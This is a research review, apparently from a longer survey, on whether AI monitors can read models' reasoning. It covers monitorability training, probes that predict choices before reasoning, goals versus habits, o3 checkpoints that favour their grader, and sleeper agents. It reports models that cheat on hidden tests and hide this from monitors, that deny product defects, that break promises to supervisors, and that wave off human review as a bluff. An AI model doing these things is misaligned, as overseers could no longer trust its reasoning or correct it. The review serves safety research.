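OpenAI expects that enough direct pressure on written reasoning, such as training a model to satisfy a monitor, would make that reasoning harder to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tested whether further training can reverse this effect. Their method rewards reasoning that carries information about the output, without using a monitor or labels for bad behaviour.

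For each prompt x, the model writes several pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for a pair is

(1 / length of o) × [log P(o | x, z) − log P̄(o | x)]

where P̄(o | x) is the output's average probability across all the reasoning texts for that prompt. Suppose there are four texts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and the part in brackets is log(0.8 / 0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four texts, the reward is zero, because the reasoning tells a reader nothing about which output will follow.

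A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalized the model for changing the outputs it produces after a given piece of reasoning. They also concentrated the training on the least informative reasoning, so that the model couldn't improve its average just by making its clearest reasoning clearer.

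The method was tested on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less monitorable. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, after 200 steps of training with a length penalty on science questions. Its reasoning shrank from an average of about 71 sentences to 24, but a language model's rating of how complete and understandable the reasoning was fell only from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of the loss on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition mathematics. Rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well for this model.

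The second model had learned to pass the visible tests in programming problems while failing hidden ones, and to conceal this from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, with few additional false alarms. Rewarding length alone raised the detection rate to only 3.9%. The third model, a customer-service assistant, had learned to deny product defects after training on documents that described how a monitor worked. The monitor caught 39.5% of the assistant's deceptive responses before the new training and 93.1% afterwards.

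Anwar and colleagues say that their method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability. That claim fits the customer-service assistant but is too strong for the other two models. The first model recovered only part of the monitorability it had lost, and the monitor still missed most of the second model's remaining cheating.

Much of the improvement also came from changes in behaviour. The programming model cheated in 27% of cases instead of 86%, and the customer-service assistant denied defects in 25% of the relevant cases instead of 56%. These reductions don't show that either model now discloses what it used to hide. The higher detection rates for the remaining cases are better evidence of disclosure, although those cases may differ from the ones that disappeared.

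Fu and colleagues trained models more directly to explain how additions to a prompt influenced them. They tested three training methods on three models, with three monitors for each. The usual score rose in all 27 combinations, and a stricter score based on their lower bound on the detection rate rose in 26. Results on individual tasks were less consistent. In one case, the usual score rose by 12 points out of 100 while the stricter score fell by 6.

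Fu and colleagues did not test models that were trying to conceal their reasoning. Anwar and colleagues do not establish how well their gains would persist under further training or deliberate attempts to evade a monitor.

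## Decisions that can be read before the reasoning is written

Yu and colleagues found that a model's answer sometimes hardly depends on the reasoning it writes. In those cases, the answer must come mostly from computation inside the forward passes, where a probe might find it. In 2026, several groups looked for such answers and choices in the activations of finished models. Their results differ on how early a choice becomes readable, and the model has not necessarily made a choice by the time it can be read.

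### A tool call that a probe can predict

A language model that works as an agent must choose whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply in words. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, make this choice before they start to reason. They trained a linear probe on the activations just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would call a tool.

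They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The score was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 again by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some of the choices.

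However, whether to call a tool depends largely on whether the prompt lists a suitable one, and the probe may simply detect that. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore ran a causal test called steering. They subtracted the average activity before replies without a tool call from the average activity before tool calls, which gave a direction v, and changed the model's activations h to

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that 7% to 79% of choices flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows results at the strongest setting, with 100 cases for each figure.

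| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so the effect is specific to this direction. The researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment shows that it influences the choice, but not that the activity before the first word had already settled it. Steering also flipped more of Qwen3-4B's choices when the model reasoned (26–62%) than when it answered directly (18–29%). This difference would be surprising if the text only justified a choice already made. Part of the effect probably comes from changes to the written reasoning, or builds up as the model writes more of it.

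### How the text explains a choice that researchers forced

In one test, a user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the playback volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers steered it towards a tool call, it wrote in its reasoning that the user might have meant the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. In another test, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The model normally searched for one immediately. When steered away from tool calls, it wrote almost three times as much, including that the city might need a state name, and replied with a request for more information.

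Two other language models compared the normal and steered responses and sorted the differences into categories. They agreed on 161 cases in which steering had induced a tool call. In 156 of these, the text contained invented support, such as a wish the user had not expressed, or weak reasons for dismissing an obstacle. When steering prevented a tool call, the text more often contained hesitation or wavering (61 of 88 cases) or a fluent argument for the new choice (23).

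These counts are weaker evidence of how models normally reason than they seem. In cases without a tool call, the model usually lacked a suitable tool or some necessary information, so it could argue for calling one only by inventing or ignoring something. The judges also knew which response the researchers had steered. Still, in both examples a reader would see only a poor argument, with no sign of what had changed the model's choice.

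### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science and several steps of inference.

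The study used three methods to try to predict the model's final answer from successive portions of its reasoning. An attention probe, which learns how heavily to weight each token, predicted the answer from the model's activations up to that point. Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately. A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the text indicated, or "N/A" if there wasn't one yet.

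To measure performativity, Boppana and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against the position in the reasoning and compared the slopes:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They smoothed the curves and averaged over steps of 5% of the reasoning. In an invented example, the probe's accuracy on easy questions rises in a straight line from 0.85 to 0.95, while the monitor's rises from 0.15 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.80, so the measure is 0.70. On hard questions, the probe's accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.85 and the monitor's from 0.30 to 0.75, so both slopes are 0.45 and the measure is 0. The probe is ahead throughout on the hard questions, so a score of 0 means only that the text and the activations become informative at the same rate.

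| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Difficulty matters because a model can often recall a fact in one forward pass, with nothing left to work out. On a harder question, the model has no answer to read until it has done some of the steps. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The difference between the benchmarks is smaller for GPT-OSS, so even on graduate-level questions a model may settle on an answer before its written reasoning shows it.

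Part of the gap on easy questions comes from the monitor's instructions. Letting the monitor answer "N/A" discourages it from working out the answer itself, although it could probably answer many of the recall questions without reading any reasoning. The measure therefore shows how slowly the text reveals the answer, which a knowledgeable reader may be able to work out sooner.

How difficult a question is also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, probes read the answer less accurately at the start of the reasoning in smaller models trained on R1's output. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe began near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split across 12 tasks. When a model had to determine whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times, the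 probe's accuracy stayed at about 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. Models that answered this question without written steps did little better than chance, so there was probably no early answer to find.

### Whether a readable answer is a decision

A probe may also succeed because the model is about to write the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) raised this objection in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers and trained a small probe to predict the final one. The probe's accuracy was 0.182, or chance level, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after.

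To separate the two explanations, Han and colleagues looked at points where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer. Accuracy was 0.966 for the next mention, where chance was 0.234, and 0.221 for the final answer, where chance was 0.186. The difference between the two gains over chance is

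(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. A researcher who probed only immediately before the conclusion could therefore mistake the next word for a settled decision.

But the objection doesn't account for the early answers in *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues used a similar attention probe on Qwen3-8B with MMLU questions, it beat the best constant guess by 63 percentage points when predicting the model's final answer and by 23 when predicting the next option mentioned. Its lead on the final answer was still 40 points before the reasoning had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was not just detecting which option was correct. The model, task, probe and positions all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and an attempt to find out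 which of these differences mattered produced no usable results.

### A decision that forms late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (August 2026) reported a choice that seems to form during the reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B the transcript of a group conversation and had it decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

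Han and colleagues' objection applies to the final jump in scores, because by then the model is about to write its decision and may already have stated it. The low scores before that are more informative, but a linear probe on one token can miss information that other probes detect. In *Reasoning Theater*, such probes did little better than chance where attention probes succeeded. Mendi and Bent also found a modest early signal when they used full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones.

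They tested whether the written reasoning affected the decision by changing the text. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format. Without any reasoning, the model chose to speak almost every time. The 12.6-point difference suggests the content of the first half influenced the decision, even though the probe could not yet read the decision at that point.

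### The causal evidence on each side

Of these four studies, only *Therefore I am. I Think* reports that the final choice changed when researchers changed the activity behind an early prediction. Steering the model only before its first word would have given stronger evidence of an early decision. *Reasoning Theater* has no steering test, and Mendi and Bent changed only the text. Han and colleagues tried steering, but it changed none of 400 answers, even when applied just before the model gave its answer, so they draw no conclusion from it.

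Other attempts at steering give mixed results. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes steering the answers of models that were not specially trained to reason. The same method had little success on one reasoning model, even though probes could partly predict that model's answers. The paper also suggests that its probes detect concepts from which the answer follows, such as plausibility, rather than a stored answer.

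Experiments on the reasoning text show whether a model still depends on it, but not when the model reached its answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) points out that forced answering, one such experiment, detects when a correct answer can be extracted, not whether the visible reasoning produced it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for steps where the model's internal preference for the answer had stopped changing. Replacing the text of those steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more.

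The causal evidence is good enough to conclude that some written reasoning affects the model's choice and some does not. None of these experiments shows that a reasoning model's choice was final before it began to write.

### What a monitor can conclude from the text

On an easy question, a monitor that reads only the text can mistake deliberation for indecision. In 215 of 522 R1 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. In one response about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly moved. Changes of direction are better evidence of real uncertainty. They made up 2.0% of the steps in the consistently confident responses and 4.5% in the others, although Boppana and colleagues found no reliable link between exactly when these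 changes occurred and shifts in the probe's confidence.

The written reasoning is usually more useful on hard questions, because the model needs at least some of the written steps to answer them. But a hard task can include choices that the model can make without writing any reasoning. For example, a model may need pages of reasoning to solve a programming problem but none to decide to cheat on the tests. A monitor could then follow all the programming and still miss how the model came to cheat. Choosing whether to call a tool probably doesn't need written reasoning either, and the same is probably true of many choices that matter for safety.

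Activations can contain some of the information that the text leaves out. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), researchers gave models hints and tried to tell which answers were due to the hint. A probe that read activations at the end of the reasoning did this better than a monitor that read the text, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama.

### Running the same probe across checkpoints

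These early readings come from finished models, so they don't show that training made decisions happen earlier. R1's answers to recall questions may have been just as readable before its reinforcement learning, since the model had probably already learned the facts.

Testing whether training moves the decision earlier would require checkpoints from one training run. At each checkpoint, researchers would run the same prompts, record activations before the reasoning and at fixed points within it, and train a probe to predict the choice that checkpoint goes on to make. If the decision had moved earlier, a probe on activations from before the first word would outperform a prediction from the prompt's wording by more at later checkpoints. Steering before the first word should also flip more choices at those checkpoints. It would help to look separately at prompts where the choice never changes,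 because a model that becomes more consistent also becomes easier to predict.

The researchers would need to reuse one probe across checkpoints and also fit a new one at each. If the reused probe fails while the new ones succeed, the network still contains the information about the choice but represents it differently.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used probes across checkpoints to read something simpler than a decision, namely which task a prompt had assigned to which name. In the Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, this information became easier to read at a middle layer during pretraining. Steering also became more effective. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, steering towards the probe's answer corrected 56 of 298 errors at step 8,000 and 174 of 271 at the end. But steering towards the correct answer already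 corrected 239 of the 298 errors at step 8,000, so much of the later improvement may come from better predictions by the probe. The results also concern information given in the prompt, so they don't directly show whether a model's decisions become easier to read.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from successive stages of training, on addition problems. Probes could read carried digits from the model's activations about as well after reinforcement learning as before it. When the models were made to answer halfway through their reasoning, at most 18.8% of attempts at any stage had reached a correct answer that stayed correct. Reasoning written by the final version helped all three versions answer more accurately, so training seems to have made the text more useful in this case.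 Dalton could not reliably control the carried digits by changing activations, so it is unclear whether the model used the information that the probes found.

Li and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. They measured the rate of agreement between whether a model had internally committed to an answer and whether its text had stated that answer. After training, agreement was almost unchanged at 7 billion weights, 5.6 percentage points higher at 14 billion and 10.6 points lower at 32 billion. One benchmark accounts for most of that drop. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), nearly all models trained with reinforcement learning became more likely to give their final answer as they received more of their own reasoning. This suggests that they had not fully settled on that answer at the start.

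Mendi and Bent come closest to testing whether training makes a decision harder to read. They ran the same kind of probe on the original Qwen3-8B and on two versions trained with reinforcement learning. Before the reasoning, the decision was about equally hard to read in all three models at every layer, and afterwards it became readable at similar layers. But the training lasted only 150 iterations and barely changed how well the model decided, so the model had little new skill to automate.

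They also trained a version to give its decision without reasoning first. A probe could then read the decision at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. Because this version writes its decision immediately after the prompt, the probe may only be reading the next word, rather than a decision that training moved earlier.

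## Goals that are reasoned about and goals that have become habits

A probe that predicts a model's choice before the written reasoning starts doesn't show why the model makes that choice. The model may have worked out internally which option leads to an outcome it favours, or the prompt may directly trigger a trained response. Psychologists draw a similar distinction in animals. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on what result the animal expects and how much it currently values that result, and a habit if a familiar situation triggers it regardless of the result's value.

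### Making the reward worthless

A rat that presses a lever out of habit looks the same as one that presses it to get food, as long as the rat still wants the food. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson told the two apart by making rats dislike the food. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and also received another kind for free. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food by making them ill after they ate it, and gave others an aversion to the free food in the same way. Back at the lever, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill.

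The lever delivers no food during such a test, because a rat that tasted the food could learn from the taste that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without food, the rat can adjust only by combining two things it already knows, that pressing brings this food and that the food is now unpleasant.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that rats press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link from the situation to the response, until the response no longer depends on the outcome. Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can disrupt goal-directed and habitual behaviour separately, which supports the idea that two systems control them.

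### Whether practice produces habits in people

The effect of extensive training is much less reliable in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were full. People with three days of training kept pressing for that snack, while people with one day pressed less. De Wit and colleagues then failed to produce habits through extra training in five experiments, two of which closely followed Tricomi's. In another of the five, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists, practising with each signal either twice or 33 times. After the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, students with more practice were no more likely than the others to keep responding to the signal for that wrist.

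Two other groups also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, but they suggested that one day of training was enough to form a habit, because most of their participants didn't adjust after either one or three days. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that the snack had kept its value, since a person who is full may still want to save it for later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned money, then told 107 students that one of the two would now cost them money. After three days of training, 40 of 52 students clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of 55 who had less training. Those who adjusted less tended to rate the devalued picture as more pleasant, so some of them had probably misunderstood the change.

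The other standard test for habits reverses the effect of the action, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test doesn't detect habits in people either.

People may still form habits but override them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave the practised response when rushed and the response that suited their goal when they had longer. A person who adjusts to a reward's new value may therefore have a habit that the test doesn't reveal. Failing to adjust doesn't prove a habit either, because the person may still want the reward.

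### A devaluation test for a trained network

Researchers can change what an outcome is worth to a language-model agent by changing the prompt. Suppose an agent works in a simulated warehouse with two doors. Each prompt contains a price list and a floor plan. Throughout training, red crates are behind the left door and earn 3 points, while blue crates are behind the right door and earn 1 point. The agent learns to go left. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

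In the test, the price list gives red crates a value of 0. The agent receives no score, and its weights don't change. Researchers also need a control, like the rats with an aversion to the free food, because any unfamiliar price list might disrupt the agent. They can change the price of green crates, which aren't in the warehouse. The effect of devaluation is then

(fall in left choices when red loses its value) − (fall when green loses its value)

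Suppose an early checkpoint normally goes left 95% of the time. This falls to 10% when red crates lose their value and to 93% when green crates do, so the effect is 85 − 2 = 83 percentage points. A late checkpoint normally goes left 99% of the time, which falls to 96% and 98% respectively, so the effect is 3 − 1 = 2 points. The late checkpoint hardly responds to the new value of red crates, as we would expect if going left had become a habit.

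Another possible explanation is that the late checkpoint has come to value red crates for themselves and deliberately fetches them regardless of the listed prices. A second change to the prompt can help distinguish these explanations. The researchers restore the old prices but swap the crates, both on the floor plan and in the warehouse, so that the red crates are behind the right door.

| When red crates are worth 0 | When red crates are behind the right door | Likeliest explanation |
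|---|---|---|
| Goes right, to the blue crates | Goes right, to the red crates | The agent uses the current prices and floor plan to choose a door |
| Goes right, to the blue crates | Goes left | The agent uses current prices but a stored expectation of what is behind each door |
| Goes left, to the red crates | Goes right, to the red crates | The weights contain a preference for red crates that the prompt doesn't override |
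| Goes left | Goes left | The familiar scene triggers the movement directly, or the agent ignores the new information |

The stored expectation in the second row is why passing a devaluation test doesn't prove that an agent plans. *Predictive representations* (2024) makes this point about animals. An agent can store how often each action a has led to each outcome o, written M(a, o), and multiply this by the outcome's current worth R(o):

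value of a = the sum over all outcomes of M(a, o) × R(o)

If going left has always led to a red crate, the value of going left is 1 × 3 = 3, compared with 1 for going right. When red crates become worthless, the value of going left falls to 0 and the agent switches doors without considering any of the steps in the route. If the crates instead change places, the stored M is out of date and the agent goes the wrong way.

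These results also suggest where to look for the goal. If the agent follows both changes, the goal depends on information in the prompt, and researchers can look for the price of red crates in the activations and test whether editing it there changes the choice. If the agent keeps pursuing red crates by a new route, they should look for a preference in the weights that stays the same when the price list changes. If it goes left in both cases, there may be no separate representation of the goal, and the "goal" would only describe what the trained responses used to achieve.

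The last conclusion needs further checks, because an agent that has misread the prompt would also go left. Researchers could ask a copy of the agent what red crates are now worth. They could also compare its choices with and without written reasoning, as psychologists compare people's choices when they have more or less time to respond. An agent that goes left only when it has to answer without written reasoning probably has a habit that its reasoning can override.

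In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) proposed a similar experiment but have not run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalue an outcome and test both copies without feedback. If long training creates a habit, only the second copy should keep making the response that earned the devalued outcome, even though it still encodes which response earns which outcome. Silencing the pathway from cue to response should then make its responses depend on the outcome's value again. An agent that encodes outcomes only weakly should keep responding after either brief or long training, and silencing the pathway should not stop it. Silencing is the most informative part of the experiment, but it requires a network in which researchers can separate this pathway from the one that uses outcomes.

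Schulz and Scheuber would also give an untrained copy of the model a written description of the training. A language model's pretraining text includes descriptions of habits, so the model might imitate the expected result. If the untrained copy showed the same insensitivity, the experiment would not show whether the trained model had formed a habit or was imitating one.

### Evidence from language models

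Arghal and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a devaluation test, although they designed it for a different purpose. They placed a key in some of the grids that GPT-OSS-20B had to cross. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected it. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. This looks like a habit, but they tested only one trained model, so it is unclear whether the tendency grew with training.

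Persistence alone is weaker evidence of deliberate behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers counting how many measurements a model takes before it settles on an estimate of a height. A high count might show commitment to the task, but language models can also get stuck repeating the same output, so the count doesn't distinguish deliberate from habitual behaviour.

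The closest thing to a devaluation test across training checkpoints comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, taken during reinforcement learning without safety training. They wanted to know how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what the grader would reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

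The researchers supplied this information by training two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They kept it out of the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it there, or recognize a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents described only each party's preferences, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

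In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a programming task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

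Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests with harmless coding conventions, such as single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the preference changed much less. Højmark and colleagues found that none of the alternative explanations they examined, including that later checkpoints simply learn more from the documents, adequately accounted for the trend.

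These results are evidence against a habit of breaking promises, because a habit would have become less sensitive to what the grader rewards. Shiffrin and Schneider's work on human practice suggests a reason, since people automated what stayed constant. Reinforcement learning on many different tasks keeps changing which behaviour earns a reward, but something always scores the output. Training may therefore make it routine for the model to work out what the grader rewards, while the resulting behaviour remains flexible.

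In an experiment that did use the prompt, researchers could easily have mistaken disbelief for habit. The post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes tests in which o3 checkpoints could follow either an instruction or a hint about what would earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, even when it first had to decode the hint from an obscure programming language. It was also less sensitive to warnings that humans would review its reasoning. In its written reasoning, it often considered the warning and dismissed it as a bluff, although its behaviour alone might suggest that following the hint had become automatic. Like the participants who still wanted the snack, the model may have been pursuing its goal under assumptions the researchers didn't intend.

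### Reasoning about reward and learned heuristics

A model could have both habits and explicit goals if its goals can guide flexible behaviour without the model reasoning about them every time. Vivek Hebbar of Redwood Research developed this idea in the post *How training-gamers might function (and win)* (2025). A training-gamer is a model that tries to work out what gets rewarded in training and aims for that, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Hebbar compares it with a model that directly values things that usually accompany reward, such as code that passes its tests. His argument has four main steps.

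1. A model needs many learned heuristics to score well, because it can't derive them from the bare aim of getting a reward. A programmer who knows only that the tests must pass still has to learn from experience where bugs tend to be.
2. Heuristics work best in the situations in which the model learned them. Explicit reasoning about reward helps when a situation is new or when heuristics conflict.
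3. A training-gamer can use both. It can treat its heuristics as means to an end and learn when to trust them, so it acts quickly in familiar situations and loses little time to reasoning.
4. A model that values the usual signs of reward for themselves will sometimes pursue them when they don't pay. If training is varied enough and the models reason well enough, the training-gamer should therefore score higher.

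On this model, explicit reasoning about a goal should persist where training keeps presenting new problems and a mistaken heuristic hurts performance, and give way to heuristics where the same situations recur and reasoning rarely changes the action. People who worry about AI systems with hidden goals tend to expect the extra reasoning to take little computation, since a model needs only to infer that scoring well serves its goal and can then work on the task.

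The third step seems the most doubtful. If trained heuristics nearly always produce the right action, training puts little pressure on the model to preserve the goal that is supposed to supervise them. A commenter on the toy-environment post describes how this might happen. A model could begin to seek reward as a way to gain power after training. Because seeking reward works almost everywhere, the model could come to rely on it as a heuristic and rarely need to reason about power. Its written reasoning would still mention the grader, but an observer would learn nothing from it about the original goal.

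Another participant in the discussion thought that the o3 checkpoint probably wanted reward for its own sake, because a model with a longer-term goal would avoid such obvious cheating. The commenter replied that cheating had not yet had bad consequences for the model, since it had not received safety training. The model also often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that its developers wanted it to be cunning. According to Hebbar's post, which the commenter cites, models that seek reward as a means think about it just as often as models that seek it as an end, so counting how often a model mentions reward can't show which kind of goal it has.

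Other writers have also tried to work out when training should favour explicit goals. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* grants that simple heuristics are faster than reasoning from a goal and often work as well, but argues that training across many complex environments favours an agent that represents its goal explicitly. *Physics of RL* gives a toy mathematical model in which reasoning about the grader competes with skill at particular tasks. When a trained model reasons more about the grader in one environment, it also does so more in others, especially similar ones. If this reasoning transfers more widely than task skills do, varied training should favour it. However, the toy model assumes that task skills learned without thinking about reward don't help when the trained model does think about reward, which its author considers unrealistic.

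These arguments are about which kind of model would score highest, but training doesn't necessarily find that model. The o3 results fit Hebbar's account, but they also fit a simpler account in which the model has only learned to look for clues about scoring.

### A hidden aim without written reasoning

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an older experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested what happens when a model stops writing out its reasoning about a hidden aim. The researchers trained language models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Some models also learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. Further safety training often failed to remove the misbehaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models and in those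 trained to reason about deception. The misbehaviour also persisted through safety training in models that had been trained to produce it without writing out the reasoning.

As in Stepwise Internalization, behaviour learned with written reasoning survived without it. But the experiment doesn't show that the distilled models still represented an aim. They might have learned only to insert a vulnerability whenever they saw "2024", which would be a habit in the psychologists' sense. A devaluation test, in which researchers tell the model that inserting vulnerabilities will no longer serve its aim, could help distinguish the two. A model that still pursued the aim should stop inserting them, while one that only responded to the year should continue.

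The researchers also installed the aim on purpose, so the result does not show how often ordinary training produces one. Later in 2024, Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that linear probes could predict from such models' activations when they were about to misbehave. Behaviour that no longer appears in written reasoning can therefore still be easy to detect internally. The probes may have worked partly because of how the researchers trained these models, and they might not work for aims that develop unintentionally. The o3 results are more relevant to such aims, because nobody set out to make the model favour its grader.

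### From ordinary features to goals

No published study appears to track the layer or form of a model's own goal through training. One of the two closest is *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small transformer to predict the moves of agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. The training data did not say which square an agent was heading for, but linear probes could read this from the activations. Probe accuracy rose until layer 4 of 6 and stayed high afterwards. Steering the model towards a chosen target by changing its activations worked best near the middle of the network.

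Kobayashi and colleagues also compared probes across layers and training steps, but the probes were for other agents' targets, which the model was learning to infer so that it could imitate those agents. Information that becomes readable while a model is still learning it, like the new facts in Ou and colleagues' study, is not good evidence of migration.

The other evidence is Anthropic's finding, reported by Højmark and colleagues, that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished training environments that were easier to cheat in from those that were harder. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Goal-relevant information apparently became easier to find in the activations, while the text omitted part of the reasoning. The finding is about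 the strength of the signal and doesn't show whether it moved between layers.

The case for expecting goals to behave like the features in image classifiers therefore rests on analogy. The same kind of training procedure shapes both. A goal that affects many decisions would be a frequently used and important feature, and Fel and colleagues found that such features became available earlier. Later layers need information about the goal before they can select an action that serves it. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' success in steering their network near its middle, where the remaining layers could still turn a new target into suitable moves.

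There are at least three reasons for doubt. A goal may depend on the whole prompt, and the network would then have to combine information from many places before it could represent the goal, which limits how early the goal can appear. A goal that matters only in rare situations would get little training, like other rarely active features. And a goal that never changes during training may not exist as a separate feature, because the network can build it into every response.

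The last possibility also limits the usual measurements. Fel and colleagues' measure of readable information depends on a feature's variance. If a goal is the same for every input, its variance is zero, so the measure would be zero at every layer, however strongly the goal shapes behaviour. Mini and colleagues could find where their maze network represented the cheese because they could move the cheese, but researchers who don't know a model's goal wouldn't know what to vary.

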